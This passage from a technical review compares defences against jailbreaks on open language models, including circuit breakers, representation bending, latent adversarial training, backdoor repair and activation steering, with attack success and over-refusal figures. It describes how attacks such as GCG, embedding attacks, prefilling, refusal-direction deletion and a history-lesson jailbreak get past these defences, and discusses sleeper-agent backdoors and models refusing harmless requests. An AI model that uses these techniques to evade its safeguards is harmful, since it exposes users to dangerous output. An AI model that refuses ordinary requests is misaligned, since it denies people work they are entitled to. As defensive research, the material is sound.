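| Rerouting | 11.2 | 3.1 |

The MLP probe came close to rerouting in Mistral and did better against the input embedding attack (13.0% compared with 15.7%). But the GCG and input embedding attacks optimised against the rerouted weights and not against the probes. This made the test easier for the probes, so the true gap is probably larger than the table shows.

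Later work has found that reading a model's internal activations is more reliable than simple ways of changing them. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared probes with specialised monitors that read the text. The best probe scored a randomly chosen harmful reply above a randomly chosen harmless one 98.2% of the time. The best text monitor did so 99.6% of the time but took much more compute to run. The paper also compared activation steering with preference training, which fine-tunes a model on pairs of better and worse answers. On one jailbreak, preference training reduced the average success rate from 41.1% to 2.7%, while the best of three steering methods reduced it only to 30.8%.

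*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports a sharper contrast in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Reading a harmfulness direction detected every harmful prompt under attack, with no false alarms. Adding the same direction to the activations restored 71 to 83% of refusals in the best settings, but it also made the model refuse 40 to 50% of harmless requests.

Neither study tested rerouting, which can learn a different change for each text instead of adding one fixed vector. Rerouting also has an easier task, because it only has to disrupt a harmful answer, while steering has to turn it into a sensible refusal. The two studies do show that a state can be easy to detect but hard to correct without affecting harmless requests.

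### Changing the data or the target

Several successors to rerouting try to fix its dependence on examples. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, added harmful multi-turn conversations to the circuit breaker set. They also added a loss that separates harmful activations from those for harmless questions on similar subjects, such as what an illegal drug does to the body. Since rerouting tends to turn harmful activations into refusal ones, their loss makes the activations for refusals (x_r) orthogonal to the original activations for these harmless texts (x_b):

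L_sep = ReLU(cos(h′(x_r), h(x_b)))

In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this reduced Crescendo's success rate from 34% to 10%. Ordinary rerouting with the multi-turn conversations also reduced it to 10%, and both versions reduced another multi-turn attack's success rate from 58.5% to 16.5%. The new loss made the model refuse fewer harmless requests, but the protection probably came from the conversations, though Lu and colleagues did not test rerouting without them. If so, the earlier weakness against multi-turn attacks was at least partly due to a gap in the examples, which developers can fill once they know about it. But the original argument promised protection against attacks that nobody had anticipated.

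Other researchers redirected harmful activations to different targets. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) criticises circuit breakers for depending on ready-made datasets. Its method prunes a model's most active abilities, such as reasoning, to expose the safety features they hide, then trains the model's activations to move closer to those features. *SafeSteer* (2026) criticises rerouting for needing a large amount of general-purpose data, and instead trains a model to imitate a copy of itself that activation steering has made safer.

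*TraceRouter++* (2026) adds the localisation step that rerouting lacks. It identifies pathways across layers that seem to matter for safety, tests them by intervention, and then realigns them. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, amplifying the pathways raised the defence's success rate from 63.2% to 75.8%, but suppressing them lowered it only to 61.4%. The pathways are therefore a good place to strengthen this model's defences, though it barely depends on them. The evidence is stronger in both directions in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that accepts images, where amplifying the pathways raised the rate from 49.0% to 78.6% and suppressing them lowered it to 18.2%. The complete method scored above 99% in three architectures.

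### Changing the loss

The method in Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, known as RepBend, replaces the cosine with a distance:

L = ½‖v_s‖ − α‖v_u‖ − β · sim + γ · KL

Here v_s and v_u are the changes in activations for safe and unsafe text. Training keeps v_s small and makes v_u large. The term "sim" is the average cosine similarity among the new activations for unsafe prompts, so rewarding it makes the model respond to them all similarly. The KL term keeps the model's predictions on safe text close to the original predictions.

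In the earlier example, rerouting achieves its goal once (3, 4) has moved to (−4, 3), a distance of about 7. RepBend keeps rewarding movement beyond that point, without limit. Simko and colleagues note that this makes training hard to balance and that someone has to decide carefully when to stop it.

Across eight sets of attacks and harmful requests, RepBend reduced the average attack success rate in Llama to 3.1%. The rate was 8.6% with a circuit breaker that Yousefpour and colleagues trained themselves and 8.0% with the one Zou's team published. Most of the gain over Yousefpour's circuit breaker came from the input embedding attack, which succeeded 41.7% of the time against that circuit breaker and 3.3% against RepBend. The two were about equal (2.9% and 3.0%) on the five sets that required no access to the model's internals. In Mistral, RepBend did much better on those sets as well.

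Their results also show that how well rerouting resists attack depends heavily on how it is carried out. The input embedding attack succeeded on 55.8% of requests against their own Mistral circuit breaker but only 21.7% against the published one, which used the same method with different training data.

Studies disagree about how much RepBend reduces a model's abilities. Yousefpour and colleagues report that Llama's average score on eight tests of ability fell only from 67.1 to 65.9. But when Simko and colleagues tested the published model on one of those eight, a benchmark of school-level maths problems, its accuracy had fallen from 75% to 49%.

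Simko and colleagues argue that distances between activations are meaningful only in relation to each other. Their own loss for harmful text is therefore

L_harm = ReLU(d(h′, p) − d(h′, h) + m)

where d is a distance, h the old activation, h′ the new one, p the average of the new harmful activations in the batch, and m a margin. If h′ is 2 away from p and 5 away from h, and the margin is 4, the loss is 2 − 5 + 4 = 1. It reaches zero once h′ is at least 4 further from its old position than from the harmful average, so training has a natural place to stop. A matching loss keeps harmless activations near their old positions and away from the harmful average. The original rerouting loss neither groups harmful activations together nor separates them from harmless ones.

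The methods were compared on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. REINFORCE-GCG is a stronger version of GCG. The embedding results use the best of six attempts per request.

| Attack success rate (%) | GCG | REINFORCE-GCG | Embedding, HarmBench judge | Embedding, StrongREJECT judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.3 | 52.5 | 100 | 90.2 |
| Circuit breaker | 2.9 | 13.8 | 90.2 | 29.3 |
| RepBend | 2.9 | 11.3 | 73.2 | 39.0 |
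| Triplet loss | 0 | 0 | 65.9 | 12.2 |
| Triplet loss with an adversary | 0 | 3.8 | 75.6 | 4.9 |

The two judges give different results for the embedding attack because the HarmBench judge, which was also used for the two GCG columns, tends to score a reply by its opening, even if the rest is nonsense. Rerouting should produce interrupted answers, so this judge probably makes the circuit breaker look worse than it is. But the StrongREJECT judge's figure of 29.3% is still well above the 9.6% that Zou and colleagues reported for an embedding attack. Allowing six attempts, each with different attack settings, probably accounts for part of the difference.

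The adversary in the last row is a small network inserted at a random layer during training. It learns to push the model's activations towards harmful answers, and the defence then trains on those activations instead of the ones that plain harmful requests produce. Adding the adversary raised training time to up to 12 hours on one GPU. It gave the lowest success rate for embedding attacks under the StrongREJECT judge, but did slightly worse than the plain triplet loss against REINFORCE-GCG.

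## Training under internal perturbations: latent adversarial training

The adversary that Simko and colleagues added to their training belongs to a wider family of methods that includes latent adversarial training (LAT). LAT uses optimisation to search for a limited change to a model's activations that causes bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite that change. Rerouting learns from the activations that a fixed set of harmful texts produces, whereas LAT generates new activations throughout training that target the model's remaining weaknesses.

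### The training loop

Researchers choose a layer and treat the model as two functions. The early part f turns a prompt x into activations, and the late part g turns those into an answer, so the whole model is g(f(x)). Training then repeats four steps:

1. The early part processes the prompt and produces f(x).
2. The adversary searches for a change δ to add to f(x). It follows the gradient, which indicates how a small movement in each coordinate would affect the answer, for several steps. If δ becomes longer than a limit ε, the procedure shortens it to that length.
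3. With δ held fixed, training adjusts the model's weights to make the good answer more likely.
4. The model also trains on ordinary prompts, usually without any change to the activations, to protect its other abilities.

The adversary searches again for each batch, because a change that worked on the old weights may not work on the new ones.

A one-dimensional example shows how the limit ε affects training. Suppose the model refuses a request when its activation is on one side of a boundary and answers when the activation is on the other. A harmful request lies 2 units inside the refusing side, and a similar but harmless request lies 1 unit inside the answering side. With ε = 1, the adversary can't push the harmful request across the boundary, so training has little to correct. With ε = 2.5, it can, so training has to move the boundary by at least half a unit, which leaves the harmless request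 at most half a unit from refusal. With ε = 4, the boundary has to move past the harmless request, and the model refuses both requests, unless training also moves their activations apart.

Ordinary adversarial training changes the input instead. This is slow for text because words can't be changed by small amounts, so the search has to try one replacement after another. Activations vary continuously, so following the gradient leads to a damaging change in a few steps. Editing activations can also put the model in states that no prompt can produce. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, see this as an advantage, since a model that withstands a wide range of internal changes may also withstand inputs that nobody thought to test. They use the internal changes as a substitute for unknown inputs and do not assume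 that a real attacker can edit activations.

LAT only works if its perturbations resemble the changes real attacks make to the activations. If a jailbreak moves the activations further than ε from where the plain request would put them, or in ways the training adversary never tries, there is no particular reason to expect LAT to protect against it.

### Untargeted and targeted adversaries

Casper and colleagues used an untargeted adversary, which makes the good answer y less likely without aiming for any particular bad one. If L is the loss and θ the model's weights, the full objective is

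min over θ of Σ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

The adversary searches for the inner maximum, and training moves the model toward the outer minimum. The method needs examples of good behaviour but no examples of the failure.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) improved an image classifier's trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness to 18 unfamiliar kinds of attack by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. In a text classifier, the advantage was only 1.1%. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks and suggested studying targeted adversaries in future work.

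Sheshadri and colleagues took up that suggestion later in 2024. Their adversary aims for a specific bad answer ỹ:

min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

For jailbreaks, they pair each harmful request with a refusal c and a harmful answer r. If P is the probability of an answer under the changed activations, the adversary minimises

L_attack = −log P(r) − log(1 − P(c))

and the model then minimises the same expression with the answers swapped,

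L_defence = −log P(c) − log(1 − P(r))

plus a term for ordinary prompts. Suppose the adversary finds a change that gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.8 and the refusal 0.1. The defence loss is then −log 0.1 − log 0.2 = 3.91, using natural logarithms. If training raises the refusal to 0.9 and lowers the harmful answer to 0.05 under the same change, the loss falls to 0.16. (Real answers contain many tokens, so their probabilities are far smaller.) The adversary changes activations only at the tokens of the prompt, because it and the model are optimising for different answers.

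When Sheshadri and colleagues compared targeted and untargeted adversaries on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, training with the untargeted one gave similar or slightly weaker protection against most attacks and much weaker protection against prefilling and GCG. It also harmed general performance less. Knowing which failure to target therefore helps, but mostly against those two attacks.

### What researchers have to choose

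No one has a reliable rule for choosing the layer. Casper and colleagues tried several and settled on layer 4 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-chat. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results by changing four evenly spaced layers at once, each with its own limit. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that, in language models used as classifiers, corrections worked in early or middle layers but were generally ineffective in late ones. This may be partly because a late correction leaves the model few layers in which to use it.

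The limit ε must also be chosen by trial and error. The model learns nothing if the limit is too small, but a large one can produce activations that are meaningless to it. Casper and colleagues reduced the second risk by keeping each coordinate within the range seen in the current batch. They still found the limit hard to interpret, and scaling distance by each coordinate's normal variation made no clear difference.

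The data are easier to get because language models can write them. Sheshadri and colleagues had one model write harmful requests, a second write harmful answers and a third write refusals. To protect other abilities, they initially trained on the answers in a set of ordinary conversations. For Llama-3, they instead penalised departures from the original model's predictions on those conversations, which they found generally worked better. One likely reason is that a capable model's own answers may be better than those in the conversation data.

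LAT adds an adversary to an existing training method, so the last choice is which method to combine it with. Sheshadri and colleagues added it to refusal training, preference training and several unlearning methods. Their attempt to add it to R2D2, which trains a model on adversarial text that GCG finds, failed because training became unstable.

### How little LAT needs to locate

Targeted LAT requires examples of the failure and a choice of layers, but it doesn't require identifying a circuit, a feature or a direction. In a sense the adversary locates the cause itself, since for each prompt it finds an internal change that would produce the failure, though this may differ from the change a real jailbreak causes. The approach is consistent with the finding by Hase and colleagues that the best place to edit a model may differ from the place where tracing finds the information.

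As a control, which many localisation studies lack, Casper and colleagues also trained models under random internal perturbations of the same size. LAT at the best layer usually gave a better balance between robustness and ordinary performance than this control did. The benefit therefore comes at least partly from the direction of the perturbations, not just from disturbing the model during training.

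Some later methods do use a located cause. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) deletes the refusal direction instead of running the adversary's search. Its measurements suggest that this deletion comes close to the most damaging change the search could find, so training can skip the search and the heavy compute it requires. If that holds generally, LAT's adversary may often find the refusal direction anyway.

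He and colleagues used localisation to save computing time in a different way. With eight steps, the adversary's search takes about two-thirds of the computation in LAT. They therefore scored each MLP neuron by its activation multiplied by the gradient of the loss, removed the lowest-scoring quarter, ran the search on this smaller model and applied the resulting change to the full model. This cut the computation per training step by about 20%. Adding a method that trains only 0.0118% of the parameters raised the saving to 29.6%, with what He and colleagues call a moderate loss of robustness. In both cases, localisation reduced the computation needed for training, but neither result shows that LAT needs localisation to protect a model.

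### The jailbreak results

Sheshadri and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct against six kinds of request or attack. AutoPrompt is the same kind of attack as GCG. The many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of a model complying and adds a string found by GCG.

| | Original | Refusal training | Refusal training with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests (% success) | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
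| PAIR (% success) | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling (% success) | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt (% success) | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG (% success) | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many-shot with GCG (% success) | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| MMLU (share correct) | 0.638 | 0.639 | 0.613 |

Refusal training alone achieved most of the reduction in attack success, except against PAIR, which became more successful. Adding LAT did at least as well against every attack tested, but lowered the MMLU score by about 2.5 points.

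The last column overstates LAT's own contribution, because that model also went through embedding-space adversarial training, a closely related method that trains against attacks on the input embeddings. The Llama-2-7B-chat experiments separate the effects of the two methods. In them, refusal training with embedding-space training had already reduced every attack's success rate to 4.3% or less, from as much as 27.7%. Adding LAT gave the best average robustness of the methods tested, but with rates already this low, little improvement was possible. Small differences at these rates are also hard to interpret because Sheshadri and colleagues found false positives in their automatic grader.

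The reduction in computation is clearer. R2D2 was a strong baseline, having reduced the success rate on Llama-2 to 7.3% for prefilling and 0.7% for GCG. But it needed 6,558 times as many passes through the model as plain refusal training, while the version with LAT needed 9 times as many. The LAT version therefore used more than 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 and, by Sheshadri and colleagues' estimate, about 36 times fewer GPU hours. Embedding-space training without LAT also needed only 9 times as many passes as plain refusal training, so most of the reduction comes from replacing the search over text with a continuous one.

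The researchers found the Llama-3 model relatively difficult to break by hand, but they succeeded. Their published example requires only prompt access. It presents the request as a question from a school history lesson and moves from the history of a weapon to how people make it. It uses no optimisation, and a person could come up with it in a few minutes. Six automated attacks had low success rates against the model, but this evidently did not mean that working prompts were hard to find.

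### Newer models and more varied adversaries

Researchers have since rerun LAT on newer models, though not on much larger ones. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* tested it against 12 jailbreaks on four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. On three of the models, LAT achieved higher peak safety than steering with sparse autoencoder features. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two were about equally safe, but LAT reduced the model's usefulness markedly more. Developers can also adjust the strength of steering after training, whereas LAT fixes the trade-off between safety and usefulness during training. LAT used about twice as much training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

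The adversary in targeted LAT may aim at too narrow a range of answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* that such training mostly exposes a model to direct compliance, while real jailbreaks also elicit harmful answers as fiction, program code or text in other languages. Their adversary therefore has no target answer. It learns changes v₁ to v_K at an early layer by maximising the nuclear norm of a matrix. Each column of the matrix is the average shift c that one of these changes causes at a deeper layer.

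The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it grows when the shifts are large and when they differ. If two changes each cause a shift of length 1, the norm is √2 (about 1.41) when the shifts point the same way and 2 when they are at right angles. An adversary that maximises the norm therefore does better by finding a second kind of effect than by repeating the first. Training then teaches the model to refuse harmful requests under all the changes.

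Chen and colleagues compared this with earlier versions of LAT on three models. The results below are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. TAP works much like PAIR. The last column shows the percentage of harmless borderline requests that the model refused. The other columns show the average score from the StrongREJECT grader, where lower means safer.

| | GCG | TAP | Other languages | Code-based attack | Harmless requests refused (%) |
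|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.8 | 21.2 | 10.0 | 22.3 | 10.0 |
| Targeted LAT | 4.5 | 7.8 | 4.2 | 19.2 | 38.4 |
| Refusal direction deleted in training | 5.7 | 9.1 | 4.6 | 18.7 | 29.9 |
| Target-free LAT | 2.2 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 8.3 | 19.5 |

Targeted LAT greatly reduced the success of most attacks but barely affected the code-based one, and the pattern was the same in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. This would be expected if LAT protects a region around the states its adversary visits. The multilingual attack is a counterexample to the simplest version of that idea, because targeted LAT defended against it fairly well.

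A second problem is that the trained models can refuse harmless requests. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported that their Llama-3 model complied with 99.8% of harmless requests, which GPT-4 had written in the style of the harmful ones. On a benchmark of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones more closely, the version trained by Chen and colleagues refused nearly four times as many as the original model. This may be because, as in the one-dimensional example, training against a larger change pushes the boundary towards any harmless requests beyond it. Target-free LAT refused fewer harmless requests than the other versions on Llama-3 and Qwen2.5, though not on Mistral. The training data may have helped, because they included 1,000 separate prompts from the same benchmark.

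Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to the variety of the changes, not their number. In Qwen2.5-7B, training with the 64 most dissimilar changes worked as well as training with all 512, and both worked better than training with one targeted change. But the experiment has no condition with 64 similar changes, so it cannot separate the effect of variety from that of number. Their adversary still adds fixed vectors to activations, and they acknowledge that this explores only states near the model's usual ones.

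### Backdoors with unknown triggers

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that someone has trained a model to show only when the input contains a particular trigger. Backdoors are useful for testing repairs because researchers know which input produces the failure and can keep it out of the training data.

When the trigger is unknown, training on normal prompts provides almost no signal for changing the model's response to it, because the backdoored model already behaves acceptably on those prompts. Searching for the trigger is impractical because it can be any string. In LAT, an adversary changes the model's activations directly. If the adversary can put the model into a harmful state this way, training can correct that state without anyone knowing which words lead to it. Testing the model on the trigger then shows whether the correction generalises.

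Sheshadri and colleagues ran this test on five backdoored models that Rando and colleagues had built for a competition. Each gave helpful but harmful answers when a secret trigger appeared. The repair used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training, on a public collection of better and worse answers. In the version with LAT, the adversary changed activations at four layers to make the model prefer the harmful answer in each pair, and training taught it to prefer the harmless one anyway. Another model then scored the answers for safety, with higher scores meaning safer. These are the results for four of the models:

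| Model | Trigger, before repair | Trigger, after DPO | Trigger, after DPO with LAT | No trigger, after DPO with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| B | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| C | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| D | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

DPO alone left every score negative, and in the fifth model it made the backdoor slightly stronger. LAT raised all four scores to zero or above, while MMLU fell by less than a point compared with DPO alone. In models A, B and D, the repaired model scored higher with the trigger than the original did without it.

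The researchers also ran DPO with approximate triggers that a team in the competition had reconstructed. DPO still scored below zero on A, C and D and only 0.59 on B. LAT did better on all four without any trigger.

After the repair, every model still scored higher without the trigger (last column), so the trigger still has some effect. The gap is small compared with the one before the repair, except in model C, where it is still almost 4 points. An odd string might slightly lower a clean model's score too, so a gap of 1 or 2 points is weak evidence that a backdoor remains, but model C probably still has one.

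The researchers did not know the trigger, which made the test harder, but they knew that the hidden behaviour was harmful compliance and aimed the adversary at it, which made the test easier. Casper and colleagues had earlier tried untargeted LAT on trojans that made Llama-2-7B-chat respond to a keyword with a nonsense string, and their adversary was not aimed at that behaviour. LAT removed these trojans better than embedding-space training with one dataset and worse with another, and in some settings both methods entrenched the trojans. Knowledge of the bad behaviour is a plausible reason for the difference in results, though the two studies also differ in other ways.

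Sheshadri and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they describe their result as a solution to the "sleeper agent" problem. The name comes from Hubinger and colleagues, who trained a model to misbehave when its prompt indicated that the year was 2024 and found that adversarial training could strengthen the backdoor. The repair was not tested on that model, and a developer worried about a real sleeper agent may not know how it would misbehave. The experiment does support the shared-cause hypothesis for these five models, because a correction learned from artificial internal states mostly carried over to a trigger that was absent from the repair training. That would be surprising if the trigger used an entirely separate route.

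### Whether LAT removes anything

Sheshadri and colleagues hoped that LAT would remove the neural circuitry behind unwanted behaviour. They write that their results support this hypothesis but do not yet confirm it, and they left the analysis of mechanisms to later work.

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original, one with embedding-space adversarial training and one with untargeted LAT at layer 4. They took the differences between activations for 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions and used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the variation. In the original, the first direction accounted for 49% of the variation and the second for 5%. After LAT, the figures were 54% and 20%. Refusal had become more concentrated, although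 Abbas and colleagues had expected LAT to spread it over more directions. Most of the increase was in the second direction, so refusal after LAT is poorly described as a single direction.

They then computed a refusal direction for each model, deleted it as Arditi and colleagues had done, and counted how many of 520 harmful requests the model still refused.

| Model under attack | Refusals (%) with the original's direction deleted | Refusals (%) with the LAT model's direction deleted |
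|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4 | 10.8 |
| Embedding-space training | 24.0 | 13.7 |
| LAT | 25.8 | 16.9 |

The direction from the LAT model was the stronger attack on all three models. But with either direction, the LAT model refused slightly more often than the other two. LAT seems to have made the model a little harder to attack with a given direction, but it also gave attackers a better direction to use. Anyone with the original model's weights could in principle run LAT on them to get that direction.

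Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT models are more vulnerable to their own refusal direction than the other two models are to theirs. The difference from the embedding-trained model is clear, since that model still refused 38.1% of requests after losing its own direction. The difference from the original model is less clear, because the 95% confidence intervals for the two refusal rates, 16.9% and 20.4%, overlap.

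It is unclear why refusal became more concentrated. In Abbas and colleagues' plots of four layers, harmful and harmless requests looked less separate after LAT. This seems to count against the explanation that the model learned to push the two groups further apart, so that a limited change could no longer move a request across the boundary. The wording of the refusals in the training data may also matter. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that more varied refusal openings can spread refusal over more directions and weaken this kind of ablation attack.

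These findings are limited evidence against the hope that LAT removes circuitry. With a single direction removed, the LAT model failed to refuse about 83% of harmful requests. If most of those replies were real answers, the model could still produce harmful content, and LAT had mainly changed how it refused. However, this was untargeted LAT, which doesn't use harmful answers in training and has no loss term that would remove them. Targeted LAT does train against harmful answers, but nobody has yet run the same analysis on it. In unlearning experiments with targeted LAT, the removed knowledge came back after a little retraining, though less completely than without LAT. This also suggests that at least some of the underlying ability remained.

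## Testing a repair on nearby requests, harmful and harmless

A repaired model can have a low attack success rate and an almost unchanged MMLU score even when the repair is poor. The model may refuse only the wording of the tested attacks, or refuse everything that resembles a harmful request. MMLU is unlikely to reveal either problem, because few of its questions look like harmful requests. Researchers also often score MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters, which doesn't detect refusals.

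A better test uses requests close to the one that prompted the repair. The model should refuse the harmful ones and still answer the harmless ones.

### Four hundred failures and their neighbours

PatchBench is a benchmark built for this purpose. Canesse and colleagues started with 27,870 prompts from 37 public jailbreak datasets, cut them by hand to 15,314, and gave these to eight open chat models, ranging from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to Llama-4-Scout, with 109 billion in total. The classifier WildGuard flagged 6,380 unsafe answers. Another language model ranked these by harmfulness, and the researchers read the top 200 for each model and kept 50 from each. The resulting 400 failures concern weapons (38.5%), cyber attacks (36%) and crime, fraud and abuse (25.5%).

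The benchmark pairs each failure with the model that produced it, because there is nothing to repair when a model already refuses a prompt. Of the 309 distinct prompts, 241 appear for only one model, though other models may also have failed on these prompts without having them included in their final 50.

For every failure, a language model writes 19 harmful variants: ten paraphrases, translations into French and Spanish, three versions with changed punctuation, three with spelling or grammar mistakes, and one with upper and lower case swapped. It also writes ten harmless neighbours. Five keep the structure of the request but change its aim, and five reuse its harmful words in an innocent question. For a request about how to steal a car, one of the first five might ask how to wash a car, and one of the second five might ask how many cars thieves steal each year.

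PatchBench then computes two scores:

harmful neighbour correction = refusals of the source prompt and its variants / 20

benign neighbour preservation = harmless neighbours that the model does not refuse / 10

Suppose a repaired model refuses 18 of the 20 harmful prompts and answers 4 of the 10 harmless ones. It scores 90% for correction and 40% for preservation. Someone who measured only attack success would see a rate of 10% at most and might be satisfied. Combining the scores would also be misleading. The model behaves correctly on 22 of 30 prompts, or 73%, but a model that refused all 30 would still get 67%.

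The variants stay close to the source, so a high correction score is weak evidence that the repair works against roleplay, past-tense rewordings or other more distant attacks. The scores also count only refusals, so a wrong or rambling answer to a harmless question counts as preserved. Correction scores start above zero because the models tested already refused between 18 and 40% of the harmful prompts before any repair. A small rewording was sometimes enough to bring the refusal back.

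WildGuard also classifies which replies are refusals. It matched the majority label of three people on 92.6% of 202 replies, but it missed 11 refusals and wrongly labelled only 4 other replies as refusals. If it misses a fairly constant share of refusals, it will make the repairs that refuse the most harmless requests look better than they are, although Canesse and colleagues argue that the undercount affects all repairs equally.

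### Four ways to steer a model towards refusal

The researchers tested four forms of activation steering. The simplest, which they call just activation steering (AST), adds the same refusal vector r to the activations for every prompt:

h′ = h + αr

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced conditional activation steering (CAST), which adds αr only if the activation is similar enough to a separate "condition" vector that represents harmful prompts.

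The method in *AdaSteer* (2025) has no such on-off switch. It uses one vector that pushes towards refusal and another that pushes back towards answering:

h′ = h + λ_r v_r + λ_c v_c

It sets both strengths separately for each prompt, based on how far the activation lies along a refusal direction and a harmfulness direction.

*AlphaSteer* (2025) tries to make the change vanish on harmless prompts:

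h′ = h + λΔPh

The matrix P removes the part of the activation that lies along directions typical of harmless prompts, and Δ turns the rest into a refusal vector. Suppose the harmless prompts used in fitting vary only along the first of two axes, so that P keeps only the second coordinate. A harmless activation of (3, 0) becomes (0, 0), so AlphaSteer adds nothing. A harmful activation of (2, 1) becomes (0, 1), which Δ turns into the refusal vector r. But a harmless question about a dangerous subject might have the activation (3, 0.6) and would receive 60% of the steering that the harmful prompt gets. The harmless neighbours in PatchBench are meant to expose cases like this.

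Canesse and colleagues fitted each method once per model, not once per failure. Their benchmark therefore measures how precisely a general push towards refusal acts around known failures. They have not yet tested a repair aimed at the located cause of a single failure. They tuned the settings on held-out prompts that included both kinds of harmless neighbour, and a developer who tuned a repair without such prompts would probably see more over-refusal.

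### What the four methods did

Each cell in this table gives correction, preservation and the MMLU score, all in percent.

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 40.1 / 98.6 / 66.5 | 32.2 / 99.2 / 62.0 | 31.2 / 97.1 / 68.3 | 18.2 / 98.8 / 58.4 |
| AST | 95.6 / 66.8 / 45.7 | 89.9 / 63.2 / 40.4 | 88.4 / 47.8 / 62.1 | 87.1 / 28.4 / 41.2 |
| CAST | 82.5 / 82.4 / 63.1 | 67.5 / 91.4 / 60.8 | 81.5 / 70.8 / 68.2 | 58.5 / 76.8 / 57.9 |
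| AdaSteer | 87.9 / 84.4 / 64.0 | 77.2 / 96.0 / 50.2 | 88.5 / 65.3 / 62.5 | 87.6 / 86.7 / 54.4 |
| AlphaSteer | 92.5 / 94.2 / 61.6 | 73.2 / 95.8 / 51.7 | 87.7 / 73.8 / 65.8 | 65.8 / 94.8 / 48.2 |

With AST, Gemma refused most of the harmful prompts but also about 72% of the harmless ones. AdaSteer corrected slightly more failures in the same model while preserving 86.7% of the harmless neighbours, so this level of correction doesn't require refusing so many harmless prompts. Llama was harder to repair precisely, and no method preserved more than 73.8% of its harmless neighbours.

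Neither MMLU nor the preservation test can replace the other, because a repair can lower one score much more than the other. CAST is the clearest example of a loss that MMLU can miss. It lowered MMLU by 0.07 points and preservation by 26.3 points in Llama, and by 0.52 and 22.0 points in Gemma. AdaSteer showed the opposite pattern in Mistral, where it lowered MMLU by nearly 12 points but preservation by only about 3, perhaps because the repaired model still answered harmless questions but answered them less well.

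CAST's apparent harmlessness on MMLU does not extend to every benchmark. *AlphaSteer*, which promotes a rival method, found that CAST scored 0% on two sets of maths problems with every model tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the condition classified most maths problems as harmful, so the model refused them. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) used CAST to reduce toxic text and found that the condition often failed to trigger. This protected the model's other abilities but limited the reduction in toxicity, especially in a small Gemma model. The condition's errors probably depend a lot on the examples used to set it.

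The repairs also differed in which harmless requests they blocked. In Llama, the harmless requests AlphaSteer blocked mostly shared the harmful request's structure, and far fewer shared its words. An over-refusal test that used only alarming words would have missed most of this damage. CAST blocked more requests with similar structure in Llama and more with shared words in Gemma. This may partly be because CAST's harmless training prompts were ordinary instructions, so its condition could have learned to detect the form of jailbreak prompts as well as their content.

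When GPT-4o rather than Mistral Large wrote the neighbours, the four methods still ranked in the same order on scores averaged over the models. But individual scores moved by as much as 10 points, so small differences in the table mean little. For example, CAST's preservation in Llama fell from 70.8% to 60.6%.

The check on Llama-4-Scout is a better reason to be cautious about the rankings. Without a repair, the model scored 18.0% for correction and 98.6% for preservation.

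| Llama-4-Scout | Correction (%) | Preservation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AST | 62.5 | 94.5 |
| CAST | 44.6 | 94.6 |
| AdaSteer | 73.6 | 84.2 |
| AlphaSteer | 79.7 | 74.8 |

Repairs that corrected more again preserved less. But AST, which preserved the fewest harmless neighbours in all four smaller models, preserved nearly the most here. AlphaSteer preserved the fewest, though it had preserved the most in three of the smaller models. Differences in steering strength may explain some of this, but a repair that was precise in one model may not be precise in another.

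These results don't necessarily apply to representation rerouting or LAT. Both change the weights, and training can teach the model to respond differently to texts that a fixed steering rule would treat alike. They could therefore be more or less precise than steering, but Canesse and colleagues tested neither method. For circuit breakers, the closest evidence comes from tests of over-refusal.

### Circuit breakers on ordinary and borderline requests

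Zou and colleagues measured over-refusal on 500 non-toxic English requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Rerouting raised the refusal rate from 2.2% to 6.2% in Llama-3-8B and from 2.0% to 3.4% in Mistral-7B. Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model without this repair, refused 20.6%. The researchers counted replies containing typical refusal phrases. For the rerouted models, they also measured how improbable the text was, since a circuit breaker can make a model produce nonsense instead of a refusal.

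Days after the company Gray Swan released the rerouted Llama, the blog post *Breaking Circuit Breakers* reported a much larger effect. Refusals on prompts from the OR-Bench benchmark rose from 4% to 38.5%.

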